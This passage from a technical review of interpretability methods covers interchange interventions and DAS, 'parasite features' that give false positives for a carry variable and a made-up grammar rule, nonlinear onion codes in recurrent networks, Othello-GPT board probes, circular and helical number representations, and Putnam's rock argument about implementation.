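| Llama 3.1, country of a city | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama 3.1, language of a city | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama 3.1, position of the right choice | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | No entry | 81 (94) |
| Qwen 2.5, position of the right choice | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Llama 3.1, carry in addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | No entry |

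Both entries beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on the city questions. The simpler entry did as well there as the one with the extra network, but on the carry it did no better than DAS.

The gains may not come from a more flexible map. According to Arad and colleagues, the team used the extra network only during training, so the final featurizer may have been little more flexible than a rotation. In that case, the network may just have helped the search find a better rotation.

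The organisers also caution that expressive featurizers can find variables that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls to rule out that the featurizer, rather than the model, learned the variable. The benchmark has no such control, because its score depends only on the model's final answers.

### Tracking a concept and controlling it

We also can't tell from a good score on one variable what else the intervention changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences they had labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained sparse autoencoders and linear probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

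The autoencoders' features looked well separated when judged only by what they responded to. Most tracked a single concept, although predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features.

The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the last layer measured which concepts changed. The selectivity of a feature is

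(size of the change in its own concept value) / (sum of the sizes of the changes in the values of the other concepts)

Standard autoencoders had an average selectivity of 0.25 to 0.31. The best type on Pythia keeps only the few strongest features for each input, and it scored 0.84 in one setting and 0.53 in another. The denominator of the selectivity ratio sums at least seven changes, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that the feature mostly controlled something else. But steering one concept clearly affected unrelated ones.

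Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so these side effects did not come from interactions between features. Two features can therefore act independently and still both change the same concept, so checking that they occupy separate subspaces isn't enough.

The study's result is a reason not to assume that a direction that tracks a concept also controls that concept and nothing else, although the study didn't test DAS and setting a feature to five times its maximum is a severe intervention. The study also cites earlier work in which the autoencoder features that detect a concept in the input hardly overlapped with those that control it in the output. DAS trains on outputs, so its training favors combining a direction that detects a concept with one that controls it.

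### A carry that a rotation cannot find

Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that this can happen with one of the benchmark's own variables, the carry. In the benchmark's algorithm, the model adds the last digits and the first digits separately. If the last digits add up to more than 9, the carry is 1, and the first-digit sum goes up by 1.

For example, the base 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the base gets the source's carry, the algorithm outputs 81.

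Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but a rotation alone can't isolate the carry. Sutter and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible by applying an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates after the rotation, leaving the thousands of others unchanged. At layer 20, swapping only the first coordinate then gave the predicted answer on more than 96% of sums that were not in the training data.

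The map is still linear, and it has only a few more adjustable numbers than a rotation. Many researchers would take this result as evidence that they had found the model's carry variable, and it could be, since a rotation can fail on a real variable that the model encodes in a skewed way. Sutter and colleagues argue that the result is not evidence of a carry variable.

### Reading in one direction and writing in another

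When a linear featurizer swaps a single coordinate, the earlier formula for a linear swap becomes

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The map reads the difference between source and base along the vector r and writes the change along w. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, but with other linear maps r and w can differ, as long as r · w = 1.

A *discriminative direction* D separates the inputs by the value of the variable. A *steering direction* S changes the output in the way the variable is supposed to. If the network normally doesn't connect the two directions, a map that reads along D and writes along S creates a *parasite feature*, a variable made of two unrelated parts.

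For example, imagine a network whose activation vector has two coordinates, (d, s). Coordinate d is about 1 for sums with a carry and about −1 for sums without one, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate s is about 0 on all real inputs. If someone pushes s above 1, the network adds 10 to its answer, and if they push it below −1, the network subtracts 10. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1).

| Base | Source | Base vector | After the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
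|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | 39 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 25 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 91 | 91 |

Every swap gives the right answer, although the network never uses d.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this under three conditions:

1. **Steerability.** There is a direction S and a threshold δ_S such that the network outputs the answer for "variable true" whenever the activation along S is above δ_S, and the answer for "variable false" whenever it is below −δ_S.
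2. **Discrimination.** There is a direction D and a threshold δ_D such that the activation along D is above δ_D on every input where the variable is true, and below −δ_D on every other input.
3. **Sufficient separation.** D and S are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_S) / (2δ_D)

Here "spread" is the largest difference along D between two inputs with the same value of the variable. "Max" is the largest distance from zero along S on any real input, and "gap" is the smallest distance between a real input and the steering threshold.

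The third condition ensures that the map can amplify by a suitable amount. In the example, suppose w = (1, λ) and the real inputs have |d| between 0.9 and 1.1 and |s| at most 0.1. Two sums with a carry can differ by up to 0.2 along d, so a swap between them moves s by up to 0.2λ. This has to stay below the gap of 0.9, or the answer might change when it shouldn't. A sum with a carry and one without differ by at least 1.8 along d, so a swap between them moves s by at least 1.8λ, which has to exceed 1.1 to push every input past the threshold. Any λ between about 0.61 and 4.5 meets both requirements.

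A rotation can't amplify a difference along d. If base and source have the same s, it can move s by at most half of their difference along d, at an angle of 45 degrees. In the example that is about 1, which isn't always enough. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for rotations, but it needs the stricter condition that δ_D is larger than max + δ_S.

### When gender controls the verb

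The carry is a plausible variable, so it is hard to tell whether finding it is a false positive. False positives are easier to recognise when the hypothesis is absurd, so Sutter and colleagues made up a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

A thought experiment shows why a map could find this rule in a model of ordinary English. Suppose we give such a model an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no connections to later layers. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, but a map can combine the extra neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number, so that swapping "gender" changes "is" to "are". Real models already have directions that separate inputs by gender, so a map can do this without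 the extra neuron.

In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues trained the rotation with the 2 × 2 matrix on 400 pairs of sentences and found strong effects on 50 new pairs. The table gives the best layer in two other models. The scores are logarithms, so a score of 2.5 means the verb required by the false rule became about 12 times as likely relative to the other verb.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and 2 × 2 matrix |
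|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

In GPT-2 Medium the plain rotation did just as well. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason open, but the rotation may have found a parasite too.

They also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment, with entertainment tied to "positive" and food to "negative". In Llama, giving "The concert was impressive and rewarding" the topic value of a sentence about breakfast could push the model towards "negative". The effect held for words not in the training data.

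### Where the real inputs sit

Sutter and colleagues examined the carry feature by varying its first two coordinates. For each point in the plane formed by these coordinates, they took a random sum from the test set, moved its activations to that point and recorded how much the answer changed. They call the resulting map an intervention landscape.

The picture is simple for a real variable. In the one for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects sat in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs, so moving a sentence to where the other kind normally sits changed the verb.

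The landscape for the carry was different. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions that added or subtracted 10 were at opposite ends of the other diagonal, away from the real inputs. If this coordinate were the model's carry, moving 27 + 64 to where sums without a carry sit should change the answer to 81, but it stays at 91. The answer changes only when the intervention pushes further, in a direction unrelated to the carry. The made-up gender rule produced the same pattern.

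Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of a parasite. The angle is weaker evidence than the positions of the clusters, because the 2 × 2 matrix can stretch the plane and change angles, whereas no invertible matrix can move a cluster from one output region to another.

A second check used the same carry information to change the answer by n, where n = 10 is the real carry. With n = 7, giving 27 + 64 the carry value of 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 84. No sensible algorithm for addition does this, yet the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 10. Its success at n = 10 is therefore hardly evidence that Llama computes a carry there.

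Llama could still have a carry variable, either in a nonlinear form, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, or elsewhere in the model.

### Does the model need the subspace?

If a model uses a variable, deleting it should hurt the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's activations at layer 20 and ran the model on arithmetic problems.

| Activations at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
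|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% |
| Without the carry feature's subspace | 98.8% |
| Without a random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Deleting this subspace made about three in a thousand answers wrong. With random last digits, about 45% of sums have a carry, so the deletion should have caused many more errors if later layers could get the carry only from this subspace. It did cause slightly more errors than deleting a random subspace, so the model may use these directions a little.

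One reason to be careful with this result is *self-repair*. Earlier studies found that when researchers delete part of a language model, later parts can compensate. Sutter and colleagues mention this, and call the ablation strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace.

The other reason is that deleting a direction may not delete the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If later layers use the second copy as well, accuracy won't drop, even though the model depends on y.

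This was the normal case in small models that Jiang trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. After the probe's direction was deleted, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

Jiang then repeated the procedure, each time training a new probe and deleting its direction, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On the bit-string task and a similar one with permutations, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the variable look unused. Deleting the larger subspaces removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

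Sutter and colleagues do not report training a new probe after their ablation. Llama's layers have thousands of dimensions, so the carry may well have been readable from the remaining ones. We can therefore conclude only that Llama hardly needs these two directions at layer 20, not that it doesn't need the carry there.

This narrower conclusion still helps to decide whether the feature is a parasite. If the feature were one of several copies of the carry, the copies that replaced it after the deletion should also have counteracted the swap, but the swap nearly always succeeded. This argument isn't conclusive, because a strong enough push could override the other copies. The landscape and the test with other values of n are better evidence because they don't depend on what the rest of the model does after a deletion.

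Jiang's larger deletion removes only what linear probes can read, so a variable in a nonlinear code could survive. In one run, the model still solved the task when linear probes could no longer read the variable.

### An earlier illusion and a reply

Parasite features generalise a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had found with DAS. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

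v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The value along the disconnected direction differs between the source and base inputs but has no effect on later layers. The value along the dormant direction can change the output but is the same on both inputs. If the source and base differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, they differ by Δ/√2 along v, and swapping the value along v moves the activations by Δ/2 along the dormant direction. This changes the output, although swapping the value along either direction alone would not.

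Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs of directions should be common in a transformer's MLP layers, the small networks inside each block. A layer's hidden units affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, which has far fewer outputs than inputs. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 3,072 hidden units feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output.

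They found an example in the name-completion task, where DAS identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that a small edit to a model's weights can work in the same way. This could explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers that don't appear to store them.

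The same mathematics can also be interpreted to mean that the layer really holds the variable twice, with opposite effects. Activations along the directions (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2 and (v_disconnected − v_dormant)/√2 both differ between the inputs, and both can change the output, but in normal operation their effects cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues find this interpretation implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer that lies between two parts of the model that communicate a feature.

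As Sutter and colleagues summarize it, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the later layers ignore. An earlier layer may write a variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. For example, it could write a truth value as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while the next layer reads only the first coordinate. The diagonal would then be the correct direction for DAS to find, even though its second coordinate has no effect.

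This is a good objection to treating every use of ignored directions as an illusion. But in the example, the coordinate that the next layer reads already differs between the inputs, whereas Makelov's dormant direction does not differ between them. Whether such a use is an illusion depends on whether the part that changes the output normally carries the variable.

Sutter and colleagues' definition avoids the dispute about ignored directions. A parasite's discriminative direction may have real effects elsewhere in the model, as gender does on pronouns, and its steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The two directions only have to be causally unrelated. Causal unrelatedness is harder to define, and instead of an exact definition they offer conditions that should be sufficient for it in general.

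Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does hold the position of the names, and confirmed it with experiments on the model's internal mechanism as well as the effect on the output. They suggest that such illusions are less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. However, Sutter and colleagues found their parasites in the residual stream, so searching there is not enough to avoid the problem.

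### Activations that real inputs don't produce

In the made-up addition network, the swap produced the vector (−1, −2), but the second coordinate is always close to 0 on real inputs. Checking for such unnatural activations might catch false features.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compares natural and altered activations for three common intervention methods: adding the average difference between two classes, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than chance variation. If every such difference disqualified an intervention, hardly any would count as evidence.

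Some of these differences are harmless, but others activate a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a network has three hidden units and outputs class A if their sum is positive. On real inputs of class A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third never is. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input of class B makes the network output A, as intended. But only the third unit is then active, with a value of 0.5, so the intervention's success doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

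Parasite features can be harder to detect because their steering direction may be active on some real inputs. The altered vector can then fall in a region that the model's activations normally reach only on other inputs, so a check for unusual activations could miss it.

Whether a difference does harm also depends on the claim being made. The conference slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. Changing the carry feature reliably shifts Llama's answer by 10, which supports the first kind of claim but not the claim that Llama adds numbers this way.

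As a remedy, the paper also proposes an extra training loss that pulls each altered vector towards the average of real activations with the same values of all the variables. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this loss made the altered activations more natural without lowering IIA. On artificial data, maps that stayed closer to the natural activations tended to work better on a related task they had not been trained on.

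In principle, this loss would work against the false carry. For 27 + 64 with the carry removed, the comparison could use sums such as 21 + 60, which has the same last digit and first-digit sum but no carry. In the made-up network, the activations for such sums are near (−1, 0), where the output stays at 91. A map that moved the activations there would no longer pass the test. Nobody seems to have tried this on Llama, and the paper warns that an intervention can still use hidden pathways even if its activations are more natural.

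## Nonlinear codes confirmed by other evidence

False features like the carry are a reason to distrust flexible maps, but at least one kind of network stores variables in a form that no linear map can isolate. If we avoid flexible maps, we can't isolate those variables.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks that read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to output them in the same order. A *recurrent network* updates a single activation vector, its state, after reading each token, so the state had to hold the whole sequence when the output began. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units got at least 95% of test sequences exactly right.

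Csordás and colleagues searched for the obvious variables, namely the token at each position, using a version of DAS that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. This failed on the smaller networks, so they tried pairs of neighbouring tokens instead. The table gives the percentage of interventions that worked.

| Variables and code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
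|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, linear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Pairs of tokens, linear | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Single tokens, by magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea for the last row came from looking at how the networks update their state:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × new content

Each unit has its own *gate* z, a number between 0 and 1. In the largest network, the gates of different units close abruptly at different positions, which reserves some units for each position. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before it.

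A toy version has two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and a scale that falls tenfold at each position. The sequence a, b, a becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The larger coordinate shows that the first token is a. The network outputs a, receives it back as its next input and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where b's coordinate is now larger. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

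No linear function can read the second token directly. The first coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 when that token is b, and 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 when it is a. The two sets of values interleave, so no threshold separates them. The second coordinate doesn't help because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

Changing the second token is easy if one knows what it was. To turn b into a, add 0.1 × (1, −1), which gives (1.11, 0). The successful intervention has the same form:

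h′ = h + s(j) × (e_new − e_old)

s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b

Here e is a vector learned for each token and shared across positions, and s(j) is the scale at position j. With γ and β fixed at 1, accuracy was only 21%.

Several other results support the magnitude code. It explains why the gates close gradually, and it implies that a decoder must peel to succeed. In the 64-unit networks, a probe designed to peel was 98% accurate, while linear and multilayer probes that predicted the whole sequence at once failed, as did a recurrent probe that didn't receive its own earlier outputs. Making a probe nonlinear was therefore not enough. The linear search did work on equally small networks that had learned the task without receiving their own outputs as inputs, so it can find linear codes in networks of this size.

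The featurizer's form also counts in its favour. Its inverse is a weighted sum of token vectors, so unlike the featurizer in the impossibility proof, it can't send each new combination to whatever activation vector gives the right answer.

The intervention's accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because the intervention also works on the largest networks, where each position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates in those networks also close in order, so a decreasing scale can imitate the gates' effect. The code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and they didn't look for it in transformers.

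### Othello-GPT

In another well-known case, a linear map turned out to be enough to recover a variable that had seemed to need a nonlinear one. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. After it was trained on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time.

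They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two layers | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The more flexible probe barely helped on the untrained network, so it evidently couldn't compute the board from the moves by itself. To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

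In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black and white. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a linear probe on colours and 98.7% for a nonlinear one. They could flip a disc just by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the nonlinear method.

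Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. This is an exclusive or, which no linear function of m and t can compute but a small multilayer probe can. So if the network stores m and t linearly, colour will look nonlinearly encoded.

The linear probe's poor score on colours fits this explanation. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 76%.

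The original interventions couldn't distinguish the two descriptions because, on any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes whose it is. The better probe is not the only evidence for "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on whose discs are where, not on their colours.

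Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board explains only part of how the model works. Late in the game, the model often predicts the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use shortcuts at this stage, although editing the board representation still changed the moves it predicted.

### A badly chosen variable

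A researcher may therefore need a nonlinear map because they have chosen a combination of the network's variables instead of the variables themselves. The same thing happened with the 256-unit recurrent networks. Linear interventions on single tokens worked 18% of the time, while those on pairs of tokens worked 97% of the time. However, switching to pairs didn't help in the two smallest networks.

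Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which variable is natural. If a neuron in a network that computes gravity holds the square of a distance, we could call it a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. This choice doesn't affect interchange interventions, because copying the squared distance from another input also copies the distance. But the choice between colour and "mine" does affect them, because copying "mine" between a game where black is to move and one where white is to move doesn't copy the disc's colour.

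### Circles inside planes

Days of the week don't fit well on a line, because Sunday comes just before Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days and months in order around circles. They identified these circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looking at the activations each group reconstructed.

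They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for location, for example, might split into independent features for latitude and longitude. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the values that the other can take.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. The researchers then moved the activations for the starting day to the point on the circle for a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended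 mainly on the point's angle.

GPT-2 also has these circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. Finding a circle is therefore not evidence that the model can calculate with it.

These circles don't require a nonlinear featurizer. Engels and colleagues point out that each one lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. A rotation can align that plane with two coordinates, and swapping both of them swaps the day. The need for a nonlinear featurizer depends on whether a variable has a subspace to itself, not on whether its values form a curve. In the onion code, all the positions share the same directions, so no rotation can separate them.

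In the earlier example of a truth value on two concentric circles, swapping the whole plane works if only the distance from the centre matters in that plane. If the angle holds a second variable, swapping the plane changes both variables, and separating them requires polar coordinates.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more elaborate curve for numbers. In their model, the activation vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix times the list

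a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry places numbers along a line, and each value of T adds a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. Together, the line and circles form a generalized helix.

With such a code, a model could add numbers by adding angles. In 27 + 64, the last digits are 0.7 and 0.4 of a turn around the circle with period 10. They add up to 1.1 turns, which ends at the digit 1. On the circle with period 100, 0.27 and 0.64 of a turn add up to 0.91, which is the position of 91. No step needs a carry, which might be one reason the search for a carry in Llama found a false feature.

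Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations by regression. They put the fitted vector for the right number into a run with a different number and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The table compares results in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, for the helix, the whole activation vector, principal components and a polynomial.

| Task | Whole vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
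|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

This is better evidence than a high score from a flexible featurizer, because the formula allows only nine functions of a and the regression fits the activations rather than the model's answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

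The helix still does worse than principal components on three of the six tasks, so it probably misses part of how the model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one for the sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that carry out such a step. Given "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would in ordinary addition, and converts the result to February in later layers. It doesn't rotate around the circle of months. The sum appears at layer 18, but probes can't reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

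The evidence includes transfer between tasks. The researchers used DAS to find linear subspaces for the answers to sums and to month questions, then copied activations within these subspaces from month questions into ordinary sums. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. Linear probes trained on ordinary sums could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the intervention was strong. Switching off 28 neurons at layer 18 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

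About 17 of these neurons multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other when the model works with months, weekdays or hours. Adding angles requires products of this kind, since

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The computation is therefore nonlinear, but the helix lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, so a linear map can isolate it.

### Ring or spokes

Many researchers now call such curves *feature manifolds*, which are smooth curves or surfaces whose points represent values of a concept. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved a model's activations along this curve, the output changed smoothly.

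Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days represent anything in the model. They fitted the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activations around it at a constant speed. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The change was smoother at layer 28, but activations there affect the output almost directly, so this smoothness is weak evidence that the model represents a continuous quantity.

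Time of day does little to fill the gaps between days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activations towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

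They also looked at weekdays in ordinary web text. The preceding words often moved the activations, but moved those for all seven days together. After subtracting this shared movement, they found seven clusters with few activations between them.

These results suggest that the model uses seven separate states arranged in a circle. A featurizer that assigned a continuous "time of the week" to every point on the ring would fit the geometry but describe values that the model doesn't seem to use. The conclusion may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

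*Block-sparse featurizers* can also handle concepts with several dimensions. They work like sparse autoencoders, but each feature is a group of directions instead of a single one. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many separate features, whereas a single block can span the plane containing the circle. According to Zaghw and colleagues, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the visual concepts recovered this way typically have two to four dimensions. This is evidence against treating every concept as a single direction, but each block is still a linear subspace.

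### Does any language model need a nonlinear map?

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, has a lot of support, including the board in Othello-GPT and the sums in Llama. The circles count against the claim that every feature is a single direction. The small recurrent networks are a counterexample to the strong version, that networks encode all their variables linearly.

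None of this shows that a pretrained language model uses a variable that no linear subspace can isolate. Engels and colleagues left the question open in 2024, and the later studies of circles and helices don't settle it. Sutter and colleagues cite the onion code and the helix, among other work, as growing evidence of nonlinear encoding. But the onion code comes from small networks trained on a single task, and the helix fits in a linear subspace.

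Such variables may still exist. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions, which could favour codes like the onion. Most intervention methods also work only with linear features, so they could easily miss a nonlinear one.

The weekday plane may be the closest candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the day became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre, mostly along the spoke for one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

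The angle reflects the day, and the distance from the centre reflects how certain the day is. If later layers read both from this plane and use them separately, polar coordinates can isolate the two variables in a way that no rotation can. However, the experiments on uncertainty only recorded where the activations were, so they don't show whether the model uses the distance. Testing that would require changing the distance and checking whether the model's confidence in the day changes.

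## Which maps count as finding a computation

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton (a simple kind of computation) if we describe the object's states in a suitable way. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

### Putnam's rock

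The computations in question are *finite-state automata*, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam claims that from 12:00 to 12:07, a rock runs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

The argument assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let s1 stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on up to s7. Let a be "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b be "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, since we can give each minute's states whatever label we need.

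Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every such program, that view can't explain the difference between a rock and something with a mind.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes, whereas an automaton's rule covers what it would do from any of its states. In slightly different weather, the rock might have been in an unlabeled state at 12:03. And if the automaton also has states C and D, which this run never reaches, nothing about the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C. A system implements the automaton only if it would reliably make every transition, including those that don't occur in this run.

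This demand is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers shows that any object with a clock and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to, implements every automaton without inputs. To implement an automaton with inputs, an object needs the right outputs, a dial and a record of all the inputs so far. Consider a program that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. A machine that always outputs zero also implements this program if we add a dial and such a record, because the record determines which state the prime-checking program would be in. The primality check then happens in the mapping from the machine's states to the program's states. Similarly, when a layer only copies two objects and a featurizer compares them, the comparison happens in the featurizer.

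To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires states with several parts, each in its own physical region, that respond correctly in every combination. A contrived system can still meet this requirement if every part stores a full record of all the parts. But with three parts, the records triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, which is more than any real object could store. Chalmers still counts such systems as false implementations and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details.

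In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, arguing that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the states of one particular run. A trace is not enough for a network, because we want to explain its answers to many inputs.

### Do interchange interventions meet the demand?

Swaps largely rule out mappings like Putnam's. Each swap tests what the network would output if one variable had a different value and the others stayed the same, including combinations of values that no input produces. Putnam's mapping covers none of these counterfactual cases.

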